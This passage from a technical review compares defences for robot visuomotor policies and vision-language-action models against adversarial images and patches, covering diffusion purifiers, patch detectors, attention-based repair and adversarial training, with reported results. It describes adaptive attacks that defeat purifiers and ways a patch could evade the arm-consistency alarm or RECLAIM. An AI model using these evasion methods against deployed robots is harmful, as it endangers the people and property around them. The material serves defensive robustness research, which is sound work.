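The factor $p(x)$ measures how plausible $x$ is as a clean image, and the exponential measures how well $x$ fits the noisy data. In the example, the exponential is about $e^{330}$ times larger for the attacked image than for the clean one. The clean image can be the more probable of the two only if $p(x)$ favours it by an even larger factor. Spread over 21,168 values, that is a factor of only 1.016 each, and a speckle that never occurs in real photographs could easily be that implausible. A perturbation that resembles a soft shadow may not be, and an attacker who knows about the purifier can look for such perturbations.

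### Attackers who know about the purifier

Later researchers attacked DiffPure much more effectively than its inventors had. The table shows the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 classifier on attacked images after DiffPure had cleaned them. The perturbation budget was 8 of 256 brightness levels, or about 0.03, close to the budget Chen and colleagues used against diffusion policies.

| What the attacker knows | Accuracy (per cent) |
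|---|---|
| No attack | 89.0 |
| The classifier, but not the purifier | 89.6 |
| Only the outputs of the defended system | 82.8 to 85.4 |
| Everything, with the attack of 2022 | 70.6 |
| Everything, with the attacks of 2023 | 46.8 to 46.9 |

The attack in the second row reduced the classifier's accuracy to zero without the purifier, but had no measurable effect with it (accuracy was slightly higher than for clean images because the test used a sample of 512 images). This is the strongest result in favour of purification. It suggests that a perturbation calculated for a published diffusion policy might fail if the operator had added a purifier the attacker didn't know about.

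The last two rows differ because attacking through a purifier is hard. The attacker has to calculate how a change to the image affects the final output through about a hundred applications of a large network, which takes a lot of memory. Nie and colleagues used a numerical shortcut, which Lee and Kim found gave inaccurate results. Lee and Kim instead approximated the purifier with a shorter chain of steps and calculated through that exactly. With the same type of attack and the same perturbation budget, this cut DiffPure's accuracy from 74.4 to 46.8 per cent, so the earlier figure had reflected a weak attack.

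Kang, Song and Li (2023) reached almost the same number by another route in *DiffAttack*. They found a way to calculate through the full chain and also disrupted the steps in between. This lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 70.6 to 46.9 per cent. On ImageNet, with half the perturbation budget, accuracy fell from 40.9 to 28.1 per cent for one standard classifier and by similar amounts for two others. The new attack gained less when the perturbation was smaller. With half the budget on CIFAR-10, DiffPure's accuracy was 71.9 per cent, compared with 82.8 under the older attack.

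Other purifiers did worse. Lee and Kim cut the accuracy of GDMP, another diffusion purifier, from 75.6 to 24.1 per cent. The accuracy of DISCO, which cleans images without diffusion, fell from 47.2 per cent to zero.

During denoising, GDMP steers the result towards the input image, which preserves detail. A robot designer might well want this feature, so GDMP's failure matters for robotics. Lee and Kim tested GDMP without this guidance and with two kinds of it.

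| Guidance towards the received image | Clean images (per cent) | Under attack (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.7 | 38.4 |
| By squared pixel difference | 90.0 | 24.1 |
| By structural similarity | 93.8 | 6.9 |

The guidance improved accuracy on clean images but evidently also helped preserve the perturbation. An engineer who tunes a purifier only on clean rollouts, to keep the can's edges sharp, could make the same mistake without noticing.

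Randomness seems to give DiffPure some protection. When Nie and colleagues removed the random term from the denoising stage, accuracy on clean images rose slightly to 90.8 per cent, but accuracy under their own attack fell from 70.6 to 39.9 per cent. An attacker can reduce this protection by averaging over many random runs, as the stronger attacks do.

Knowing only the purifier is less useful to an attacker than knowing the whole system. In another test by Nie and colleagues, the classifier's accuracy was 85.0 per cent against perturbations designed only to make the purifier reconstruct the image badly, and 75.9 per cent against an attack on both the purifier and the classifier. To mount the joint attack on a robot, an attacker would need both the policy and the purifier. This is plausible if the operator has downloaded both, but harder if the operator has trained a private purifier on images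 from the robot's workplace.

The strong attacks are also slow. Lee and Kim's attack required 4,000 passes through the purifier for each image, which rules out a live attack on a moving robot. A universal perturbation would avoid the delay, but a single pattern would have to survive purification in every scene and with every draw of noise. The tests on classifiers gave each image its own perturbation, so they provide little evidence of how hard that would be.

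### Purification compared with adversarial training

The main alternative for classifiers is adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images, but this mostly protects against the type of attack used in training. Nie and colleagues compared DiffPure with a classifier trained against attacks that can change each pixel only by a limited amount. That classifier was right 49.0 per cent of the time under the attack it had trained for, but only 4.8 per cent of the time when the attacker slightly warped the image instead. DiffPure scored 70.0 and 55.0 per cent against the same two attacks. The attacks available in 2022 were weaker, so DiffPure's absolute figures are probably too high, but the comparison illustrates the appeal of a defence that doesn't depend on predicting the attack.

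Under stronger attacks, purification no longer beat adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Lee and Kim measured 46.8 per cent accuracy for DiffPure and 66.0 for the best adversarially trained classifier of the same size. They raised the purifier's accuracy to 55.8 per cent by cleaning each image eight times, adding more noise in later rounds, and combining ten such runs. On ImageNet, their version reached 42.2 per cent and the best adversarially trained classifier 39.1. Kang and colleagues later used a newer attack to reduce DiffPure's ImageNet accuracy to 28.1 per cent, from the 38.7 that Lee and Kim had measured, so the repeated version might lose its narrow lead under that attack.

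Combining purification with adversarial training can be worse than using one of them alone. Nie and colleagues reported that purification made adversarially trained classifiers more robust, but Lee and Kim found the opposite with their better attack. One such classifier scored 69.0 per cent alone, 58.2 with a purifier that added 100 steps of noise, and 53.0 with 200 steps. Anyone who wants to protect a diffusion policy with both defences would therefore need to test them together.

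### Newer purifiers and larger images

More recent designs adjust the noise to the image. Divide-and-Conquer adds more noise to the regions that a network attends to most, and SSNI estimates how much noise each image needs. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested both on an agent that looks at an image and makes a choice. The agent runs on Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes images and text and outputs text. Like a robot policy, the agent depends on small details in a larger scene, but it has no action head and doesn't control a robot.

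In one task, the agent answered questions about text in photographs. In the other, it picked the requested product from five pictures on a web page of 960 by 540 pixels. The diffusion model inside the purifiers handles images of 256 by 256 pixels, so researchers usually shrink every image to that size. Lin and colleagues compared this with cutting the image into overlapping tiles at its native resolution and cleaning each tile. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the agent lost with a four-step version of Divide-and-Conquer when there was no attack.

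| Task | Image shrunk | Native resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about writing | 35.7 | 4.0 |
| Choosing a product | 16.5 | 3.0 |

In the task with writing, part of the gap may arise because Lin and colleagues combined 8 purified copies per answer for the shrunk images and 20 for the others. In the product task they combined the same number for both, and accuracy still fell more than five times as much with the shrunk images as with the others. The result also held for new images and for a second model.

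The published policies for the Can task use images of 84 by 84 pixels, so a 256-pixel purifier would have to enlarge them. It may be better to train a purifier at 84 by 84 pixels on frames from the demonstrations. The loss from shrinking would arise with policies that take larger images, if a designer shrank those images to fit an existing purifier.

Cleaning only part of the image doesn't avoid the loss of accuracy. Lin and colleagues found that purifying just the product pictures reduced accuracy about as much as purifying the entire page, while purifying everything else barely reduced it. The purifier damages the same details that the decision depends on and the attacker targets. In the Can task, these are presumably the can and the gripper.

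In their attacks, Lin and colleagues changed the picture of one wrong product by up to 0.25 per pixel, which is clearly visible. Yin and colleagues set the same limit for the patches they used to steer robots, but those patches covered a quarter of the image, whereas a product picture covers only 6 per cent of the page. The next table gives the agent's accuracy on 60 pages.

| Defence | Attacker unaware of the defence | Attacker aware of it |
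|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 40.0 | 8.3 |
| Four-step purifier | 87.5 | 57.5 |
| Four-step purifier with more noise | 89.2 | 80.8 |

JPEG compression and the standard four-step purifier each lowered accuracy on clean pages by 3 percentage points, but the purifier gave much better protection for that loss. Adding more noise increased the loss to 5.3 points and apparently gave far better protection against an informed attacker. With 60 pages, the figures in the last column are uncertain by about ten points either way for both purifiers. The history of DiffPure is another reason for caution, and Lin and colleagues treat these figures as upper limits that a better attack could lower.

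The newer ideas gave no measurable improvement here. When Lin and colleagues switched off the attention-based regions in Divide-and-Conquer, its accuracy under attack changed by no more than chance would explain. SSNI reached 56.7 per cent, while a fixed amount of noise that did the same harm on clean pages reached 75.0. SSNI's estimator scored smooth perturbations much like ordinary picture content, so SSNI hardly raised the noise in response. About nine-tenths of the energy of these perturbations remained on the product picture after the four-step purifier was applied. This fits the calculation with Bayes' rule, in which a perturbation that could plausibly be part of a real scene is the hardest to remove.

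### Can a purifier keep up with a robot?

DiffPure is too slow to clean each camera image before the policy uses it. Nie and colleagues ran it with 100 steps on a V100, an older data-centre graphics card, and it took 10.6 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 11.1 seconds for an ImageNet image. They concluded that the method was unsuitable for real-time tasks. The ImageNet image took only slightly longer despite having 64 times as many pixels, because most of the time goes into performing the steps one after another. An 84 by 84 image would probably take about as long.

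Chi and colleagues' real Push-T robot needs a new plan every 0.6 seconds, and planning takes about 0.1 seconds. To keep the arm moving, the robot would have to take new images while carrying out the old plan and clean them in the remaining 0.5 seconds. The table applies Nie and colleagues' time of 0.106 seconds per step to four images, the number needed by a policy that uses two frames from each of two cameras.

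| Denoising steps | One image after another (seconds) | All four at once (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 42 | 10.6 |
| 25 | 10.6 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 1.7 | 0.4 |

Only four steps fit in the time available, and only if the hardware can process all the images together without slowing down. Lee and Kim's more robust version is far too slow. It uses ten runs of 470 steps each, which would take about eight minutes per image at this speed if done one after another.

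Fewer denoising steps may be enough, because purification starts from a lightly noised image rather than from pure noise. When Zhang, Luo and Zhang (2023) cut the number from 100 to 25 while developing *Purify++*, accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 fell only from 89.3 to 88.0 per cent. When they generated new images with the same sampling method and as few steps, the quality was much worse. The attack in the purification test was probably mild, though, because both accuracies are far above the 47 per cent that DiffPure achieved against informed attackers. Lee and Kim, who used a stronger attack, found that more denoising steps improved robustness.

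Some fast samplers save time by leaving out the random term. In Lee and Kim's tests with 100 steps of added noise, such a sampler scored 37.2 per cent, against 44.8 per cent for the random one, but with 200 steps there was no clear difference. A sampler that shortens the delay may therefore also weaken the protection.

Lin and colleagues report more encouraging times. On an H100, a much newer graphics card, the four-step purifier took 1.05 seconds to clean a whole web page. The 200-step original took 45.6 seconds and was no better against attackers unaware of the purification. A page shrunk to a single 256 by 256 image took 0.29 seconds. The full page consists of about 15 overlapping tiles of that size, so by interpolation four camera images would take roughly 0.45 seconds. That is just within the Push-T robot's limit, but it requires an expensive graphics card that does nothing else in that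 time. The policy would also be acting on an old image, since an object moving at 10 centimetres per second travels about 5 centimetres in the half second or so before the policy acts.

### What is different about a robot

The tests on classifiers and web agents scored single decisions rather than whole rollouts. None of these purification studies tested a diffusion policy or a VLA, and some features of diffusion policies could make purification less effective than it was in these studies.

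A robot can't easily combine several purified copies of an image. Because the noise is random, each run of the purifier gives a slightly different picture. The web agent averaged its scores for the five products over four runs per page, and for questions about writing it took a vote over 20 runs. When Lin and colleagues scored the runs on writing individually, the loss on clean images rose from 4.0 to 10.8 points. A diffusion policy would output a complete plan for each purified copy, and averaging the plans could produce a bad route between two good ones, as plain regression can. Picking a single plan avoids this but gives up the benefit of the vote. Purifying four copies of each image would also take about 1.1 seconds.

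The purifier may also make still objects appear to move. The policy receives two successive frames from each camera, which allow it to infer movement. If the purifier adds different noise to each frame, it may redraw the edge of a motionless can in two slightly different places. Using the same noise for both frames should reduce the problem, but it would also remove some of the randomness that makes the purifier hard to attack.

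A purifier tends to make images, attacked or not, look more like those in its training set. A purifier trained only on tidy bins could blur a hand that reaches into the scene, or partly replace it with background. With the small amounts of noise that DiffPure uses, something as large as a hand would probably remain visible, but a cable or a fingertip might not. The purifier also would not help when a lamp changes the colour of the whole scene, since Nie and colleagues say DiffPure cannot correct colour changes.

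## Can an adversarial patch in the scene be found and removed?

In simulation, software can find most adversarial patches and undo much of the damage they do. The best results for robots come from a method that checks whether the policy locates the robot's arm correctly. It works well against patches that disrupt this, but it might miss a patch that only shifts the policy's estimate of where an object such as a can is. The evidence comes mainly from VLAs, whose visual encoders are very different from the small ones in a typical diffusion policy.

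### A strong change in a small area

A whole-image attack limits how far each pixel may change. A patch attack limits the area instead:

$$x_{\text{adv}}=(1-M)\odot x+M\odot p$$

Here $x$ is the clean image, $p$ is the attacker's pattern, $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, and $M$ is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere. The attacker can usually choose any colours inside the patch, so noise strong enough to obscure the pattern would also obscure the scene. A defender who knew $M$ could remove any pattern completely and would lose only what the patch covers, because every other pixel is unaltered. In the 84 by 84 pixel images of the Can task, a patch that covers 5 per cent of the image is a square about 19 pixels wide. The defender has to locate the patch, mask it and fill the gap with something harmless.

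Kang, Dong and colleagues (2023) found in *DIFFender* that DiffPure can't remove adversarial patches, because adding a little noise left the patch in place and adding a lot destroyed the scene. At about half the full noise level, the denoiser restored the scene but not the patch, and they used this failure to locate patches.

Their method, DIFFender, adds that much noise and uses Stable Diffusion, a text-guided image generator, to make two single-step estimates of the clean image, one with a text prompt and one without. The two estimates differ most inside the patch. DIFFender averages three such differences, keeps the area where the average exceeds a threshold, enlarges it slightly and regenerates it with the full diffusion process. The table shows an image classifier's accuracy, in per cent, on images it had recognised before the attack.

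| Attack | No defence | DiffPure | DIFFender |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 65.2 | 91.4 |
| Optimised pattern (AdvP) | 0 | 10.5 | 88.3 |
| Optimised pattern (LaVAN) | 8.2 | 15.2 | 71.9 |
| Optimised pattern and position (GDPA) | 64.8 | 67.6 | 75.0 |
| Realistic sticker, optimised position (RHDE) | 39.8 | 44.9 | 53.5 |

The AdvP and LaVAN attacks accounted for the defence only by approximating its effect. Better attacks later cut DiffPure's accuracy sharply, and the same could happen to this defence. It is weak against realistic stickers even without a better attack, probably because an ordinary-looking sticker fits the kind of image the denoiser has learned to produce.

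Most of the benefit came from locating the patch. When Kang, Dong and colleagues blanked the area instead of regenerating it, accuracy against AdvP fell only from 88.3 to 84.0 per cent. Patch size had a larger effect. In *Real-world Adversarial Defense against Patch Attacks based on Diffusion Model*, Wei, Kang and colleagues (2024) measured accuracy of 70.5 per cent with patches covering 10 per cent of the image and 56.6 per cent with patches covering 15 per cent. They had tuned the method on 5 per cent patches. The patches that Yin and colleagues used to steer robots covered 25 per cent.

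To save time, Wei and colleagues suggest regenerating an area only after the quick first stage has found a patch, since attacks usually affect few images. That reasoning doesn't suit a robot, because a patch on the table stays in view, so nearly every image needs the slow repair for as long as the attack lasts.

### Removing objects that change the plan

An earlier defence for robots dealt with ordinary clutter. Hancock, Ren and Majumdar (2024), in *Run-time Observation Interventions Make Vision-Language-Action Models More Visually Robust*, asked GPT-4o, a general-purpose model that reads images and text, to list the objects that a task doesn't involve. A second model outlined these objects in the image. For each outlined region $r$, they blurred the region and measured how far the robot's plan moved:

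$$\Delta(r)=\frac{1}{KT}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left\|a_t^k-\tilde a_t^k\right\|$$

Here $a_t^k$ is the movement planned for step $t$ from the original image, $\tilde a_t^k$ is the movement planned from the blurred one, $T$ is the length of the plan and $K$ is the number of plans sampled. If the average shift reached 2 millimetres, an image editor painted the object out.

They tested this on a real arm with Octo, a VLA with a diffusion action head, and with OpenVLA, which outputs discrete action tokens. Octo gives a different plan each time, so they averaged over five plans. Octo's success rate was normally 67 per cent. Adding five irrelevant objects cut it by a reported 40 per cent, and removing the objects that affected the plan restored the original rate. OpenVLA completed every trial in a tidy scene, lost 40 per cent of its success in a cluttered one, and regained 20 to 25 per cent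 when such objects were removed. These figures come from only 15 to 30 trials per condition.

Painting out every irrelevant object did not restore Octo's success. Hancock and colleagues suggest that Octo's training images contained similar clutter, so that a scene without any differed from them. A patch remover that edits too much could cause the same kind of harm.

The objects were not adversarial, so the trials don't show what happens under attack. Blurring an effective patch should change the plan a great deal, so the patch would be easy to flag, but only if GPT-4o lists it as irrelevant. An attacker could prevent that by sticking the patch to the can. The method is also slow, taking about two seconds to outline, test and repaint regions. Hancock and colleagues usually tested the regions only at the start of a rollout, so the method would miss a patch that appeared later.

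### Checking where the robot sees its own arm

*Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (Wang, Li and Xu, 2026) describes a defence that uses the robot's joint sensors, which a patch cannot alter. Wang and colleagues noticed that patches effective across many tasks disturb how a vision-language-action model (VLA) represents the robot. Some patches produce features resembling a second arm, while others suppress the features of the real one.

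The method first calculates where the arm should appear. It combines the joint angles with the known shape of the wrist, palm and gripper, and projects the result into the calibrated camera's image. The VLA's encoder divides that image into a grid of cells and computes a list of features $z_k$ for each cell $k$. From 1,000 clean training frames per group of tasks, Wang and colleagues calculated the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the features of robot cells (marked $R$) and background cells (marked $B$). The score

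$$R_k=(z_k-\mu_B)^\top\Sigma_B^{-1}(z_k-\mu_B)-(z_k-\mu_R)^\top\Sigma_R^{-1}(z_k-\mu_R)$$

is high when a cell resembles the robot more than the background. A softmax turns these scores into weights $w_k$ that add up to 1. The alarm signal is

$$D=\sqrt{\sum_k w_k\,d_k^2}$$

where $d_k$ is the distance from cell $k$ to the nearest cell in which the arm should appear. If 10 per cent of the weight falls on a patch eight cells from the arm and the rest on the arm itself, $D$ is $\sqrt{0.1\times64}$, or about 2.5 cells. For a patch two cells away, it is only 0.6.

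Setting the alarm threshold requires no examples of attacks. Wang and colleagues pasted random noise patches onto clean images and chose a threshold at which fewer than 5 per cent of the patched images set off the alarm.

The repair first calculates which pixels outside the expected arm region contribute most to $D$, averaged over 16 noisy copies of the image. It then blocks the encoder's attention to the corresponding cells, one at a time, until $D$ falls below the threshold or the number of blocked cells reaches a limit. The image stays unchanged. *Detect and Suppress* (2026) likewise intervenes in a VLA's internal representations without changing the image or the parameters.

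All the tests except a short trial on a real arm used LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four groups of ten tasks. The next table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over the four groups. π0 generates its actions by flow matching. The UADA attack makes the predicted actions as wrong as possible, VLA-Hijack suppresses the features of the real arm, EDPA disrupts the visual features more generally, and the phantom attack adds a picture of a second arm.

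| Policy | Attack | No defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | None | 68 | 68 |
| OpenVLA | UADA | 0 | 64 |
| OpenVLA | VLA-Hijack | 2 | 62 |
| OpenVLA | Phantom arm | 4 | 60 |
| π0 | None | 92 | 92 |
| π0 | VLA-Hijack | 21 | 89 |
| π0 | EDPA | 82 | 92 |
| π0 | Phantom arm | 45 | 83 |

These large recoveries don't depend on the patch looking strange. Five detectors that use only the image were poor at distinguishing the phantom arm from a normal scene. On OpenVLA, they scored an attacked image as more suspicious than a clean one 50 to 78 per cent of the time, where 50 is guessing, compared with 97 per cent for the consistency check.

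At the chosen threshold, the check caught 97.8 per cent of attacked images on OpenVLA and 93.8 per cent on π0. It raised false alarms on 1.7 per cent of clean images on OpenVLA and 0.9 per cent on π0. If false alarms were independent, then at the 1.7 per cent rate, 58 per cent of rollouts with 50 decisions would have at least one. The unchanged success rates on clean images suggest that an occasional false alarm does little harm.

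The evidence on natural variation is less complete. With changed lighting and backgrounds, attacked images still scored higher than clean ones in at least 90 per cent of comparisons for every attack and task group. But this measures only the order of the scores. A dim room could raise them all, pushing clean images over the fixed threshold without changing the order, and Wang and colleagues don't report how often clean images cross it. A knocked camera raises the score because the calculated position of the arm is then wrong. A turn of 5 degrees is nearly as detectable as an attack. An operator would want to know that the camera had moved, but blocking parts of the image would be the wrong response.

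Wang and colleagues call the method lightweight but don't report a measured delay. The check adds little delay because it uses features the policy already computes. The repair has to run the encoder on 16 noisy copies, then once more for every blocked cell. A patch covering 16 cells could therefore require about 32 extra passes per decision while it remains in view.

### Attackers who try to evade the check

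Wang and colleagues also let the attacker prepare for their defence. They changed UADA in two ways and tested the resulting patches on OpenVLA in one group of LIBERO tasks. In one version, the patch had to make the actions wrong while leaving the features of the real arm intact. The more strictly it preserved those features, the less damage it did, until it did about as little as a patch of random noise.

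In the other version, the attacker knew the exact formula for $D$ and penalised patches that raised it. With a small penalty, the patch still worked but the alarm detected it; a large penalty made the patch hard to detect but removed most of its effect. This test gives much better evidence than one with an attacker unaware of the alarm. It suggests that, for this attack, confusing the policy about the arm causes much of the damage.

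Both versions started from the same attack, which aims to cause any kind of failure across many tasks. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a patch made for one task might change how the policy sees an object without disturbing its view of the robot. In the Can task, such a patch could make the can seem 5 centimetres further left while the arm still appears in the right place, so $D$ would stay low.

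The defence might also miss a sticker on the gripper. The formula gives a distance of zero to every cell where the arm should be, so robot-like features there add nothing to $D$, and the repair does not change those cells. The placement tests did not cover this case, because every patch was at least one cell away from the arm. Detection was somewhat weaker near the arm in the hardest case, VLA-Hijack against π0 on the long tasks, where the share of correct comparisons fell from 95 per cent for distant patches to 90 per cent for near ones.

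Natural-looking patches that drive the robot towards a chosen action are also untested. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) describes an attacker who designs such a patch with a diffusion model, using only the policy's predicted actions and not its parameters. The consistency check can catch the phantom arm, a natural-looking image that resembles a robot, but it may miss a patch that looks like a food label.

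### Using the policy's attention to choose a repair

*RECLAIM* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that a patch receives strong attention from a VLA. Attention is the set of weights a transformer uses to combine information from different parts of its input. The gripper and the object being handled also receive strong attention, so this alone doesn't identify a patch.

RECLAIM therefore looks for attention that stays in one place over time. It scores each cell by dividing the running average of its attention by the standard deviation. It then uses the joint angles to find the arm and multiplies the scores there by $e^{-G}$, where $G$ runs from 0 (no arm) to 1 (fully covered by the arm), so a fully covered cell keeps about 37 per cent of its score. RECLAIM then examines up to five of the areas that still stand out.

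For each area, it tries nine small edits, including grey fill, blur and filling in from the surroundings, and runs the policy on the edited images. An edit qualifies only if the area had enough attention to begin with and loses enough of it. A different kind of edit to the same area must also leave attention elsewhere in a similar pattern, within a limit that Zhu and colleagues set on normal images. RECLAIM ranks the qualifying edits by

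$$J=\frac{m_0-m}{m_0}+0.3\,\frac{\Delta H}{s+|\Delta H|}$$

where $m_0$ and $m$ are the area's shares of attention before and after the edit, $\Delta H$ is the fall in the policy's uncertainty about its next action, and $s$ is a scale that also comes from normal images. An edit that cuts an area's share from 0.40 to 0.08 scores 0.8 from the first term, while the second can add or subtract at most 0.3. If no edit qualifies, the policy receives the original image.

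Zhu and colleagues tested RECLAIM on OpenVLA in LIBERO, running 80 rollouts without a patch and 240 with each kind of patch. The table shows the success rates in per cent.

| Patch | No defence | With RECLAIM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8 | 67.5 |
| Plain grey square | 67.9 | 59.2 |
| UADA with its pixels scrambled | 69.6 | 61.3 |
| UADA | 0 | 52.9 |
| EDPA | 3.3 | 53.8 |
| RFAS | 0 | 54.6 |
| UPA | 8.8 | 38.3 |

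RFAS is designed to transfer between models, and UPA pushes the arm in wrong directions. Under UADA, RECLAIM recovered somewhat less performance than the consistency check did on the same policy, though the patches and their positions differed. RECLAIM barely helped a second VLA, NORA, which succeeded in 37.1 per cent of rollouts under UADA without the defence and 40.1 per cent with it.

False alarms do more harm here. Without RECLAIM, harmless patches have no effect on average, but with it they lower the success rate by more than eight percentage points. Most of the loss occurs on the long tasks, where success with a grey square fell from 53 to 28 per cent. Zhu and colleagues did not vary the lighting or the background, so the only natural variation with results is a harmless object in the scene.

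RECLAIM searches for edits at every twentieth control step and otherwise reuses the last one if it still seems valid. Without this reuse, success under the UADA attack fell to 4.2 per cent. The defence raised the average time per step from 265 to 549 milliseconds. An ordinary step took 263 milliseconds, but a full search took 5.9 seconds. A simulation can be paused during the search, but a real arm would have to stop or continue on an old plan.

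Nobody has yet reported an attack designed to evade RECLAIM. An attacker with a copy of the policy can also calculate its attention, and could look for a patch that disrupts the policy without drawing much of that attention. The success rates in the table therefore apply only to attackers who don't know about the defence.

### The cost of finding a patch late

Removing a patch does not put the arm back where it was. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured the lasting damage in *Beyond Patch Removal*. They saved simulator states during an EDPA attack, removed the patch and let the same policy continue from each state. The policy was OpenVLA-OFT, which predicts eight actions at a time by direct regression.

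They started counting when the patch began to shift the plans more than a random patch normally would. For comparison, they started from states reached under a random patch, and from states reached by adding errors of the same size as the attack's in one fixed direction. The table gives the percentage of long LIBERO tasks that the policy still completed after the disturbance ended.

| Plans executed since the attack took hold | Adversarial patch | Errors in a fixed direction | Random patch |
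|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.9 | 92.2 | 94.8 |
| 1 | 70.7 | 96.0 | 93.3 |
| 2 | 64.9 | 94.6 | 94.6 |
| 5 | 36.2 | 87.0 | 95.7 |

After five plans, which take two seconds, the attack had left the robot in states that were much harder to recover from than those caused by equally large non-adversarial errors. No object had left the workspace, and the failed rollouts ran out of time. OpenVLA, which uses discrete tokens, showed a similar pattern. After two seconds, its recovery rate was 39 points lower with the adversarial patch than with a random one.

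A perfect repair can therefore come too late. If someone places a patch just after RECLAIM finishes a search, up to 20 steps pass before the next search. At the 20 steps per second used by Wu and colleagues, that is one second, or two and a half plans, and by then roughly a third of the long tasks might be unrecoverable. This estimate is rough because the policies differ. The consistency check runs at every decision and should normally detect a patch sooner, but a patch it misses once may look much the same in the next image and be missed again.

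The same problem probably affects diffusion policies, although Wu and colleagues did not test one. The diffusion policy for the Can task also executes eight actions before it takes a new observation, and it was trained only on demonstrations, which may contain few examples of recovery from unusual positions.

### Could these methods protect a diffusion policy?

The consistency check repairs the features before they reach the action head, and the results with π0 show that it can work with a policy that generates actions by flow matching. The Can policy's encoder is more of a problem. The VLAs have large encoders pre-trained on huge image collections, but this small ResNet-18 learned only from the task's demonstrations and may not have distinct features for the robot.

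The last layer of a standard ResNet-18 also has a coarse grid. It reduces an 84 by 84 image to 3 by 3 cells, each larger than a patch that covers 5 per cent of the image. An earlier layer has a finer grid but simpler features. A large pre-trained encoder could run alongside the policy just for the check, but a patch made to fool the ResNet might not produce robot-like features in that encoder, and the check would then miss it.

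The repair method would also have to change, because a ResNet has no attention to block. The defender would have to fill in pixels or blank out features instead, and the policy may never have seen either during training. The test with OpenVLA and π0 doesn't show how often the policy would still succeed after such a repair.

The more basic problem is that the consistency check relies on the patch targeting the robot. Patches that have to work on many tasks do this because the robot is the one thing those tasks have in common. But a diffusion policy often does a single task, so someone attacking the can-moving robot doesn't need a patch that works on other tasks and can target the can instead. Wang and colleagues leave this case open.

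RECLAIM would need larger changes, because it relies on attention and the probabilities of action tokens, and a diffusion policy with a ResNet has neither. Hancock and colleagues' blurring test is a more natural substitute, since it needs only the policy's plans and has worked with Octo's diffusion head. Starting both plans from the same random noise should make the comparison more precise. Otherwise, in a task such as Push-T, one plan might go left and the other right by chance, making a harmless object look dangerous.

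## Can a policy be trained to resist attacks?

Adversarial training, or training on attacked images, can make a policy much more resistant to attack, but mostly to the kinds of attack used in training. In simulation, it raised the success rate of π0, a VLA with a flow-matching head, from about 50 to about 90 per cent under one type of patch. Another VLA, trained against the same type of patch, still failed almost every time under a differently designed patch. There appears to be no published test of the full method on a diffusion policy.

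Adversarial training happens before the robot starts, so the policy still runs at its usual speed. Purifiers and patch removers, by contrast, add computation to every decision.

### The training objective

Ordinary training looks for parameters that predict the noise well on the recorded images. Adversarial training looks for parameters that still do so on the worst image within the budget:

$$\min_{\theta,\phi}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le b}\ \mathbb{E}_{k,\varepsilon^k}\left[\mathrm{MSE}\left(\varepsilon^k,\ \varepsilon_\theta\big(E_\phi(I_i+\delta_i),\,q_i,\ \mathbf{A}_i+\varepsilon^k,\,k\big)\right)\right]$$

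Here $I_i$ stands for the camera images at recorded moment $i$, $q_i$ for the arm's position readings and $\mathbf{A}_i$ for the demonstrated action sequence. $E_\phi$ is the visual encoder, $\varepsilon_\theta$ the denoiser, $\delta_i$ the perturbation and $b$ the budget. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over random denoising steps $k$ and random noise $\varepsilon^k$.

Training alternates between the attacker's problem (the maximum) and the defender's (the minimum). It first holds the parameters fixed and searches for a harmful perturbation of each image in a batch, then holds the perturbations fixed and adjusts the parameters. Kalra and colleagues used the same noise-prediction loss to compute their universal perturbations, so the search for perturbations is a real attack on a diffusion policy.

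The maximum stands outside the average because a real attacker has to alter the image before the policy draws its random noise. If a programmer draws one noise sample and then searches for a perturbation against it, the policy trains against an attacker who can foresee the noise. That attacker is always at least as strong as the real one, so the training may sacrifice accuracy for unnecessary protection. Drawing fresh noise at every step of the search avoids this with almost no extra computation.

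### What to attack and what to train

The noise-prediction loss is convenient but doesn't measure exactly what the robot does. With the usual scaling, the denoiser receives $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_k}\,\mathbf{A}+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}\,\varepsilon$, where $\bar\alpha_k$ is close to 0 when the sequence is mostly noise. If the altered images make the denoiser misjudge the action sequence by $e$, its error in predicting the noise is

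$$\sqrt{\frac{\bar\alpha_k}{1-\bar\alpha_k}}\;e$$

When $\bar\alpha_k$ is 0.01, this is about a tenth of $e$, so its square is about a hundredth of the squared error in the actions. But these noisy steps set the plan's general direction, and the denoiser has little information at them besides the images. A policy could therefore reach a low value of this loss in training and still start its plans in the wrong direction under attack. Giving the noisy steps more weight in the loss might help.

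The alternative is to run the whole denoising process and maximise the error in the final actions. This error is closer to how the robot behaves, but it penalises going left whenever the demonstrator went right, even if going left would also work. The method also takes a lot of computation, and Chen and colleagues found that attacks computed through the full denoising process were weaker.

A designer can also leave the denoiser alone and train only the encoder. The encoder then learns to produce the same features for an altered image as the original encoder $E_0$ produced for the clean one:

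$$\min_{\phi}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\lambda\left\|E_\phi(I_i)-E_0(I_i)\right\|^2+(1-\lambda)\max_{\delta_i}\left\|E_\phi(I_i+\delta_i)-E_0(I_i)\right\|^2\right]$$

The first term preserves behaviour on clean images, the second makes the policy resist attacks, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The loss needs no demonstrated actions or passes through the denoiser. But it treats every change in the features as equally harmful, although some hardly affect the plan and others send the arm to the wrong bin.

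Replacing the encoder with a robust one trained elsewhere is riskier. On the real Push-T robot, Chi and colleagues got their best results when the encoder and denoiser were trained together, while an encoder pre-trained on ImageNet led to abrupt movements and poor performance. The first term in the formula guards against a mismatch between encoder and denoiser by keeping the new features close to those the denoiser was trained on.

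The designer must also choose which changes the search may make. A policy that has learned to tolerate faint changes to the whole image may still fail when somebody puts a sticker next to the can. Training on both kinds of attack takes longer and requires the same network to learn more.

### The cost of the search

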